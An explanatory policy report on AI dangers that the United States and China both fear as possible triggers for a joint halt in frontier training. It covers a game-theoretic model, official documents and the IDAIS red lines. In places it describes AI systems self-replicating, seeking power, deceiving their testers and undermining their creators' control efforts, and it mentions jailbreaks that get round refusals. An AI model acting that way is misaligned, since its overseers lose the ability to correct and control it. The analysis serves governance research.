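# AI dangers feared by both the United States and China as triggers for a joint halt in frontier training

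## What makes a danger a suitable trigger for a joint halt?

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Developers run very large amounts of data through very large numbers of specialised chips to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies in the United States and China lead this work. Some proposals would have the two governments agree in advance to halt frontier training in both countries if the models turn out to be dangerous in a specified way. The halt would last until the parties had met stated conditions. The trigger is the observed capability or event that obliges them to halt.

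Suppose testers find that a model can talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, or a model copies itself onto outside machines and its operators cannot shut it down. If the agreement names that danger as a trigger, both countries halt frontier training, even if only one country's models have shown it. They resume when they have met the exit conditions, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats as a separate design problem.

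Rivals resist such bargains because what they would give up may decide which of them comes out ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this line as part of an American race narrative. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence on the grounds that China would win if America stopped and China did not. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a road map to superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of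 investment.

The resistance depends on the capability, though. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that it did so because both sides plainly benefited from preventing accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. A state's unilateral payoff is what it gains over its rival by having a capability the rival lacks. For the United States, the unilateral payoff from these devices was close to nothing, because it had no use for a Soviet arsenal that might go off by mistake. The hope behind a carefully chosen trigger is that some AI dangers also offer little unilateral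 payoff.

### Common fear, equal fear and fear of the rival

"Both countries are afraid of AI" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Common fear means that both states name the same danger, which a government can do in a strategy paper without giving up anything to avoid it. Equal fear means that both rate the danger as equally serious, which is much harder to show. When the fear is of the rival, the two states fear different things. Washington fears Chinese AI and Beijing fears American AI, and each more or less hopes for what the other fears.

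*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article on why states that want peace still arm, reprints a passage from a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have wasted its money but be otherwise no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build. Both empires could have feared the other's railway sincerely and equally, and that fear would only have led to more building.

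Rendall and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI, separating the danger that a rival overtakes you, the danger that the race starts a war, and the danger that humanity loses control of the AI. Fear of being overtaken is purely fear of the rival. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them, could be a common fear, since the damage would spread beyond the country that caused it. War is partly a shared danger because both sides would lose by it, but it grows out of the rivalry, and no laboratory test of a model would reveal it.

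Even when both states sincerely fear a danger, fear of the rival can outweigh it. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A state that cares most about its own survival then goes ahead despite knowing the danger, because it believes holding back is riskier.

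### The mutual-fear test as a two-state game

A suitable trigger must pass the mutual-fear test, which requires that both states expect to lose from a capability and that neither expects a net gain from having it alone, after accounting for the danger. A simple game-theoretic model defines this net gain precisely.

Two states each choose to halt or to continue. Measure every result from the position in which both halt, and set that position at 0. Four quantities do the rest:

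- g is the unilateral payoff, the gain from going on while the other has stopped;
- s is the loss from falling behind;
- p is the chance that one state's programme causes a catastrophe that strikes both;
- L is what that catastrophe costs each of them.

A state that continues alone gets the advantage and runs the risk, so it expects g − pL. The state that halted expects −s − pL, since it has fallen behind and is just as exposed to the other's accident. If both continue, neither gains on the other, but two programmes could have an accident. Both avoid one with probability (1 − p)², so each state expects −(1 − (1 − p)²)L.

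Take first a state that expects its rival to halt. Halting gives it 0 and continuing gives it g − pL, so halting is the best reply if

pL > g.

Now let it expect the rival to continue. Halting gives −s − pL. Continuing gives −(1 − (1 − p)²)L, which multiplies out to −(2p − p²)L. Halting is better if (2p − p²)L − pL is greater than s, that is, if

p(1 − p)L > s.

A danger is a suitable trigger for a joint halt only if the extra risk that a second programme adds when the first is already running outweighs the disadvantage of being left behind.

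A danger passes the mutual-fear test if pL > g for each state, using that state's own numbers. Equal fear is useful evidence that a danger passes, but it is not strictly necessary. If one government puts p at 0.2 and the other at 0.05, with L at 100 and g at 2 for both, their expected losses are 20 and 5, both well above 2. Equal fear is not sufficient either, because the two governments may agree exactly about a danger that both consider minor.

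In the model, s represents fear of the rival, and it does not appear in the inequality pL > g. The harm of falling behind, however great, does not by itself give a state a reason to continue when it is sure that the other has stopped, but it does make halting dangerous for a state that is not sure.

### Three invented cases

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. The table is only meant to show how the same two choices produce different games. L is 100 throughout.

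| g | s | p | Continuing alone | Left behind | Both continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | −8 | −12 | −19 | Halting is always best |
| 15 | 30 | 0.2 | −5 | −50 | −36 | Each halts only if assured that the other will |
| 15 | 15 | 0.02 | 13 | −17 | −3.96 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When g and s are 2 and p is 0.1, a state does better by halting, whatever its rival does. If the rival halts, the state gets 0 by halting and −8 by continuing. If the rival continues, it gets −12 by halting and −19 by continuing. Game theorists call this situation Harmony, and a trigger of this sort would need hardly any diplomacy.

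With g at 15, s at 30 and p at 0.2, the mutual-fear test still holds, since 20 exceeds 15. But a state that halts while the other continues ends at −50, when it could have had −36 by continuing too. This is the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit the others get nothing. They all prefer to cooperate, yet may still fail to. If q is the chance that the rival halts, a state does at least as well by halting when 5q is at least 14(1 − q), which requires a q of about 0.74 or more. Cutting s from 30 to 20 lowers that threshold to about 0.44. Jervis thought that the amount a state loses when exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and remarked that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Katzke and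 Futerman are more hopeful, because the required confidence is always short of certainty, so imperfect inspection of the other side's programme can still be good enough.

With g and s at 15 and p at 0.02, the expected loss from one programme is 2 and the gain from continuing alone is 15. Each state therefore continues whatever the other does, and both end up at −3.96 when they could have had 0 if both stopped, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The two states may well describe the danger in the same words, but they don't fear it enough to stop.

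The table leaves out a fourth possibility. If g is large and s is small, say 15 and 5 with p at 0.1, a state wants to continue when the other halts and to halt when the other continues. This is the game of chicken, and a common trigger would give each state a reason to hold out until the other stopped.

### How the result compares with other models

Published models of the AI race differ in detail but mostly agree on when it changes from one kind of game to another. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the extra gain a country can expect from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from the risk. Otherwise it is a coordination game, the report's name for the stag hunt.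 The report's model has no Harmony under ordinary assumptions because it imposes the full shared loss as soon as either country accelerates, so a second country does no further damage by accelerating and has no reason to hold back. The report lists this among the assumptions worth changing. The model above lets the second programme add its own risk, which makes it possible for a state to prefer halting alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

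*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which one state can be ahead and the outcome is uncertain. It measures the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas make pausing the best reply to a pausing rival once the harm is about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Pausing becomes the best reply to a racing rival only at about 8.9 times. Between these thresholds the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls "Trust". This wide range suggests that states will usually need assurance that their rival will pause too, and that Harmony, where pausing is best whatever the rival does, is a lucky exception.

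*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, puts the switch from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt at a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The condition pL > g gives about 11 per cent for the same ratio. The post's figure is slightly lower because it counts the prize only if no catastrophe follows.

That choice matters more for s. The model above counts the harm of falling behind even if catastrophe follows, on the view that years of subordination hurt while they last. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, a state whose s is above L/4 will never halt alone, however large p becomes. If s counts only when there is no catastrophe, the condition weakens to pL > s and the L/4 ceiling disappears. The three cases in the table come out the same either way, but the model's implications for very high values of p deserve little weight.

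### Observability and the link to training

A danger that both sides fear is still useless as a trigger if they cannot both detect it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that cooperation between states depends partly on being able to tell cooperation from defection. In a halt, each side must be able to see that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this because the data centres involved are enormous and satellites can find them. Both sides must also recognise that the trigger has occurred. This looks harder, since the evidence will usually appear first in a company's own tests, and the company and its government may have strong reasons to keep it secret. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

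Precise wording can make a danger a more suitable trigger, up to a point. A red line is an AI behaviour or use declared unacceptable, whether or not any consequence follows from crossing it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares two candidates. One forbids AI systems from seeking power, but it is unclear whether that covers a persuasive answer or a request for more computing time to finish a harmless job. The other forbids a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, which involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for. A halt would need triggers of the second sort, because if the two states dispute whether the event has happened, each has to guess what the other will do, and in the stag hunt its best choice depends on that guess.

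Checking can also expose what states most want to hide. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluations of how a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draw on sensitive security information. They add that a leading state may avoid cooperation that could help its rival catch up.

Because capabilities are hard to observe, many draft agreements limit computing power instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews schemes that would let only a joint international laboratory train models using more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also sets its limits in FLOP, although it describes limits based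 on what the trained system can do as preferable. Finke points out that better data and algorithms continue to improve models even when computing power is capped. Computing limits are therefore only loosely related to the danger. Capability triggers would track it more closely but are harder to define.

A trigger also needs a connection to training, which many red lines lack. The OECD article separates prohibited uses from prohibited behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance, for example, restricts the police force that would deploy the system. The system may remain capable of surveillance, and a state can obey the ban while training ever larger models. Stopping training makes sense when the danger lies in what a new model can do or how it behaves. The trigger would have to refer to what a model can do with its safeguards off, even if the developer says the model refuses dangerous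 requests, because refusals don't remove the underlying ability and "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round them, turn up frequently.

A halt stops all frontier training, so the g in pL > g is the gain from the whole programme. Even if the dangerous capability itself gives no one an advantage, the same training run may still improve software engineering, intelligence analysis and weapons design, and a state that continues alone gets all of those gains. Choosing a danger with no unilateral payoff therefore removes only that danger's share of g, and pL must still exceed the rest.

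### Limits of the model

Roussel and colleagues concede that their model treats nations as rational actors, although policy comes out of many smaller games inside each country. They give the four-year presidential cycle as an example of short-term calculation that can override a long-term interest. Companies are players too. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author allows that the head of an AI laboratory might count a longer life among the rewards of winning, which government officials mostly do not. The value of g may therefore differ among decision-makers in the same country. The model also gives both states the same g and s, though a leading and a trailing power are unlikely to share them.

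Experts dispute the value of p, and the two governments may not even understand it in the same way. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of that order. They admit that such surveys carry a lot of uncertainty. A difference of a few points can change the game. In the earlier case, with g at 15 and s at 30, if one government believes p is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.1, the sceptical government expects to gain 5 by continuing alone, so it continues whatever the other does. The worried government would rather see both stop, but it knows the other won't. It continues too, because it expects −36 if both continue and −50 if it stops alone.

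## Which catastrophic AI risks do official documents in both countries name?

Governments publish strategies, standards and orders that list the AI dangers they want addressed. If a danger appears on both countries' lists, that is evidence that both governments fear it, though not necessarily equally. The lists are still the natural place to start, because anyone proposing a trigger would want to quote each government's own words to it.

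### The 2024 comparison

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks named in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They include government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and extracted 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They sorted the quotations using categories adapted from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and policies, and added a category called "dangerous capabilities" for abilities that could cause large-scale harm relevant to national security.

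They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk. A strong grade meant that nearly all the material showed the same understanding of the risk, a moderate grade that the understandings partly matched but differed in important ways, and a weak grade that they mostly diverged. The only risks with a strong grade were limited transparency towards users and poor reliability. Dangerous capabilities, bias, opaque reasoning, fragility in unusual conditions and weak cybersecurity got a moderate grade, and privacy got a weak one.

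These grades measure how well the two governments understand a risk in the same way, and are a poor guide to how much they fear it. For example, both governments could agree on what an unreliable chatbot is, but neither would stop a training run over one. The details behind the moderate grade are more useful than the grade itself.

Siddiqui and colleagues found the overlap "quite strong" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. American officials wrote about these weapons often, especially the biological and chemical ones, and Chinese authors did so less often. There was some common ground on cyberattack. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned the danger of autonomous cyber capabilities, and a Chinese standard mentioned the possibility of AI writing malware. But the concern in another American order, which restricted investment abroad, was about AI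 that would strengthen the cyber capabilities of rivals, which it called "countries of concern".

American companies, including OpenAI, worried about persuasion by AI, while the Chinese documents contained little about it under that name. Chinese regulators have long policed algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, so they may classify this danger under another name. Some Chinese authors mentioned self-replication and evasion of human control, but Americans discussed them far more.

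The "quite strong" judgement on weapons rested on limited Chinese evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a mention in one safety standard, which a later draft dropped, and a state-linked institute's tests, which included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents and supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, whereas Party and state bodies supplied 82, about a third. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations. To some extent, the study therefore compares what Chinese companies wrote with what the White House wrote. Siddiqui and colleagues defend including company papers by arguing that companies help to shape policy and show how rules work in practice. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding topics for dialogue, but a company cannot commit its government to a halt.

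Two authors graded each overlap independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure inter-coder reliability, which is how often separate readers would sort the same passage in the same way, so it is hard to tell how reliable the distinction between moderate and weak overlaps is. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded after they finished the analysis.

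### What Beijing has named since

In September 2024, about three months after that analysis ended, China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) published a text that would have strengthened it. TC260 writes cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has an entry on AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically.

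Further down, TC260 lists "cognitive warfare", meaning fake news, fabricated video and social media bots that interfere in other countries' affairs. The last risk on the list is that AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. TC260 classes this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility. The list has no entry for AI on the battlefield or in nuclear command.

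Under supply chain security, TC260 complains that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain. The unnamed target is the United States, which restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the document covers China's fear of its rival as well as AI safety.

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, gives more space to catastrophic dangers. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the framework's account of the weapons danger. Models learn from broad datasets that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can also look up outside information while they answer. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to gain the knowledge and then to design and make the weapons. The framework adds that sudden leaps in intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that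 AI might then compete with humanity for control.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the weapons passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. They also point to a new appendix that lists human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI, up from last on the 2024 list. Suggested safeguards include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Version 2.0 also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The drafters fear that open-weight models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

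TC260 uses the phrase "loss of control" for several things. In 2024 it could mean a malfunction in a self-driving car or diagnostic system after misuse or attack. In 2025 "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons means that the authorities can no longer restrict access to dangerous know-how. Only the passages about AI competing with people for control describe systems that act against their operators' intentions, so counting the phrase would exaggerate how often Chinese officials raise that danger.

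Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, although they expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard that would grade AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use. China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes the draft as part of a wider programme that includes a January 2026 guide to the security of AI applications, a May guide on ethics and planned documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Regulators might eventually attach binding obligations to the grades, but the grades cover applications, and a halt would need a rule about training.

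China has also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the clause creates no new legal requirements, and official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

### The passage that disappeared

TC260 had already named some of these dangers in a text with more practical force. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from February 2024, set out evaluations for companies to carry out before launching a service and listed more than 30 specific risks. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the document also instructed developers to pay attention to long-term dangers: models that deceive humans, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or create biological or chemical weapons. In May 2024 the authorities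 published a draft that would turn the document into a more authoritative national standard, but the draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), left out this instruction.

The likeliest explanation is that drafters cut the warning when turning a technical document into a national standard because it led to no test. As ChinaTalk points out, the main body of the February text gave no further details on the long-term dangers, so companies had nothing to test. For the specific risks, a tester can put questions to a model and check its answers. The draft also had another main purpose, to stop models from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and some of the strictest tests concern politically sensitive answers.

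Four months after the draft, the same committee put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons into its governance framework, which suggests that officials had not stopped worrying about them. But this moved the danger from a standard that prescribes tests to a framework that has no requirements. The final version of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. AI Safety in China reports that it keeps most of the draft's core provisions and sets out 31 risks in five categories, beginning with violations of core socialist values.

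### What Washington has named since

Biden's order named dangers and also required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. The requirement applied to training itself, but developers only had to report, and it ended with the order.

Vice President Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, still finds many of the safety field's familiar concerns in the administration's new plan, now tied closely to national security.

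The *AI Action Plan* of 2025 says that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattack and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its biosecurity section adds that AI could help malicious actors synthesise harmful pathogens. The section proposes requiring institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers of synthetic DNA and related materials that screen both orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

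The officials mention loss of control much less clearly. They concede that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and conclude that this makes such systems hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They propose research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on methods for controlling AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects this research to be useful for the security of frontier AI, and it probably would be. But officials who see unpredictability as an obstacle to deployment may want to solve it so that they can deploy AI faster.

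The officials' case for testing American models is also partly about rivals. They argue that because America leads, the risks in its models are a preview of what "foreign adversaries will possess" before long. They also want CAISI to examine foreign systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. In the plan, they present battlefield AI mostly as an opportunity and urge the armed forces to seize it aggressively.

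According to the House Science Committee (2026), CAISI's tasks include unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The plan alone therefore doesn't require a company to stop training if it discovers one of these dangers in its own model.

### The documents side by side

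The last column of the table covers what the document itself asks for, and leaves out other laws unless it mentions them.

| Danger | Country and document | Wording | Does a duty follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | China: TC260's 2024 framework | Easier for non-experts to make and use "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons" | No. Advice to filter training data and trace end use |
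| | United States: *AI Action Plan* | "novel national security risks", including weapons development | Government testing; a proposed DNA-screening rule for federally funded institutions |
| Cyberattack | China: TC260's 2024 framework | "designing cyber weapons" | No |
| | United States: *AI Action Plan* | Cyberattacks, among the same "novel" risks | Government testing and sharing of threat information |
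| Loss of control | China: version 2.0, quoted by Jiang | AI "vying with humanity for control" | No. Advice to install circuit breakers |
| | United States: *AI Action Plan* | Frontier systems "poorly understood" | Government research |
| Persuasion | China: TC260's 2024 framework | "cognitive warfare" | No, though separate labelling standards for AI-generated content are in force |
| | United States: *AI Action Plan* | "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI | Government testing of foreign systems |

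The two governments' concerns match most closely on weapons, as both describe AI helping people make weapons they could not otherwise make. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found Americans discussing loss of control much more than the Chinese, but TC260 now describes AI taking power from people more plainly than the American plan does. Part of this reversal comes from the choice of documents, because the 2024 comparison included papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the table includes only official texts.

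### Prohibited content and added ability

Both countries name weapons risks, but they have tended to test for different things. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals in 2024, it classed the topic under content security, in a group of legal violations that also included gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on uplift, which is how much AI increases someone's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools, such as the internet, already allow. Its drafters also wanted to know how far AI's help to defenders would offset that increase.

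If the two governments made "AI that helps people build chemical weapons" a trigger, they could examine the same model in good faith and disagree about whether the trigger had occurred, because they might use different tests. A content test checks a model's answers, while an uplift test checks what an amateur could achieve with the model when its safeguards are off. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent but refuses every request to do so would pass the content test and fail the uplift test. Another model could fail the content test for repeating textbook facts about a toxic chemical, even though a library would have been just as helpful.

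The two countries' approaches have moved closer. TC260's phrase about non-experts describes ability, as the American order did, and the institute later renamed its content category "bottom lines/red lines". TC260 also recommends excluding sensitive weapons data from training, which goes further than teaching a model to refuse because the model never learns the material. But Version 2.0 suggests that a system that can look things up may still find what its developers left out. Neither TC260's 2024 entry on weapons nor the American plan specifies how much help is too much, which a trigger for a halt would have to do.

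### From published wording to fear

A government may name a danger to please an audience. To reduce this problem, Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations and concentrated on what each country told people at home. The audience for TC260's framework is less obvious. Sheehan and Singer note that both versions came with official English translations, and that the authorities presented the first as a way to build consensus among governments. But the authorities launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. The first version had also led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese agencies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect real concern.

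Chinese regulators may also have domestic reasons for naming AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the Cyberspace Administration uses the annual updates to maintain its influence while it holds back from new binding laws. A long list of risks would serve that aim, because the agency could claim authority over each one. Version 2.0 of the framework covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer leave open which of them take priority, but they observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far.

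Writing from outside the bureaucracy offers some evidence that the concern is real. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors (groups or individuals acting without a government), Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe terrorists and transnational criminal groups with frontier AI as a serious challenge to international security. The report is in Chinese, but its subject had come up in talks with Western institutions in Munich the month before, so it is not wholly independent of foreign audiences either.

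In Washington, by contrast, audience pressure has recently led officials to talk less about safety. The administration used the word far less in 2025, but that was a poor guide to its fears, because the same agency kept testing for cyber and biological dangers under a new name.

A government may also fear risks that it never names publicly. The House committee's list covers CAISI's unclassified evaluations, and a comparison of public texts would miss any classified ones. Both states have reason to keep quiet about a weakness that the other could exploit. A risk's absence from public documents is therefore weak evidence that a government doesn't fear it, especially for military uses of AI, which a standards committee and an industrial strategy are unlikely to discuss frankly.

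The mutual-fear test weighs a loss against the gain from continuing alone. Official lists give some evidence about that loss, but not about its size. Both governments are quite open about the gain. TC260's principles include giving priority to the innovative development of AI, and the American plan seeks an enduring global alliance built on American technology. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

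## What have American and Chinese experts agreed in unofficial talks?

American and Chinese experts began regular talks about AI and security in 2019. Their presidents first discussed the subject at a summit in 2023, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Diplomats call such expert meetings Track II when the participants don't speak for their governments, and Track 1.5 when officials join them in a private capacity. Participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can easily try out an idea and drop it. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reviewed a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons for Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, but it carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the government's.

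An agreement from such a meeting is evidence that informed people on both sides can endorse the same statement, and perhaps that their governments don't object, but it isn't evidence of what either government would give up.

### The dialogues that produced the red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have come closest to producing a list of triggers. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, is at Tsinghua University.

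The experts first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published their statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They wanted governments to define red lines, but they didn't say what the lines should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

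Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a line. The English text says developers "should demonstrate" this to the regulators' satisfaction. The Chinese text is a little stronger, requiring them to prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence to go on training.

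The group wrote its own red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and the signatories expected to add more:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
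- Power seeking: a system must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor may it breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not have the ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
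- Deception: a system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

To enforce them, the signatories proposed that governments register large training runs, that an international audit check each country's rules, and that countries whose rules fell short lose access to global markets.

### The five lines under the mutual-fear test

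Deception passes the test most easily, because a government gains nothing from a model that fools the government's own testers. But the better a model is at deceiving people, the less likely they are to find out, so a halt triggered by deception would mostly follow from clumsy attempts.

Power seeking also passes if "unduly" means against the wishes of the people in charge. As the first section discussed, this line's wording is too vague to test against.

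The line on replication and improvement covers two abilities that a state would value very differently. A government would probably gain little from a model that copies itself onto other machines without permission. A model that can improve itself might be the programme's most valuable product, because it would speed up everything else. The signatories allowed self-improvement with human approval and assistance, so a state could keep much of that gain. But the trigger would then depend on whether somebody in a laboratory had given permission, which a foreign inspector would struggle to establish.

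The weapons line covers "actors", which includes states. The United States and China can readily share a fear of terrorists with engineered pathogens, so both could accept the line much more easily if it applied only to non-state actors.

Cyberattack fails as a trigger for a joint halt, since either state may want an AI that can attack the other's networks. It is the clearest case on the list of a capability that both sides can sincerely deplore and still want. The signatories had no particular reason to separate it from the other four, because they were listing things that AI systems should not do, regardless of who would benefit.

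### What happens when a system crosses a line

None of the IDAIS recommendations would require both countries to stop frontier training when one system crosses a line. Under the Ditchley Park proposal, operators would shut down that system. Its developer could start training a replacement as soon as regulators agreed, and the other country would not have to do anything.

The group came closest to proposing a halt at its third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be about to cross a red line. A developer whose model exceeded one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to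 further training or deployment".

Much like a halt, that clause would stop training when a capability appears and keep it stopped until a condition is met. But it applies to one model in one country, and the word "could" lets the state decide whether to stop even that model. A joint halt needs a further rule that stops every other frontier developer in both countries, including those whose models have shown nothing alarming. Nearly all of the burden on the two governments would come from that rule.

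The Venice signatories may have stopped short of proposing a joint halt because they asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities. Registration, incident reports and safety research fit that approach, but halting frontier training would mean a concession on capabilities. The signatories did call for an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, but only as a long-term aim.

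In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and focused on deception and loss of control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements had described these risks as largely in the future, whereas the new one warned that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, global red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. They also proposed an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but did not add a rule for stopping training.

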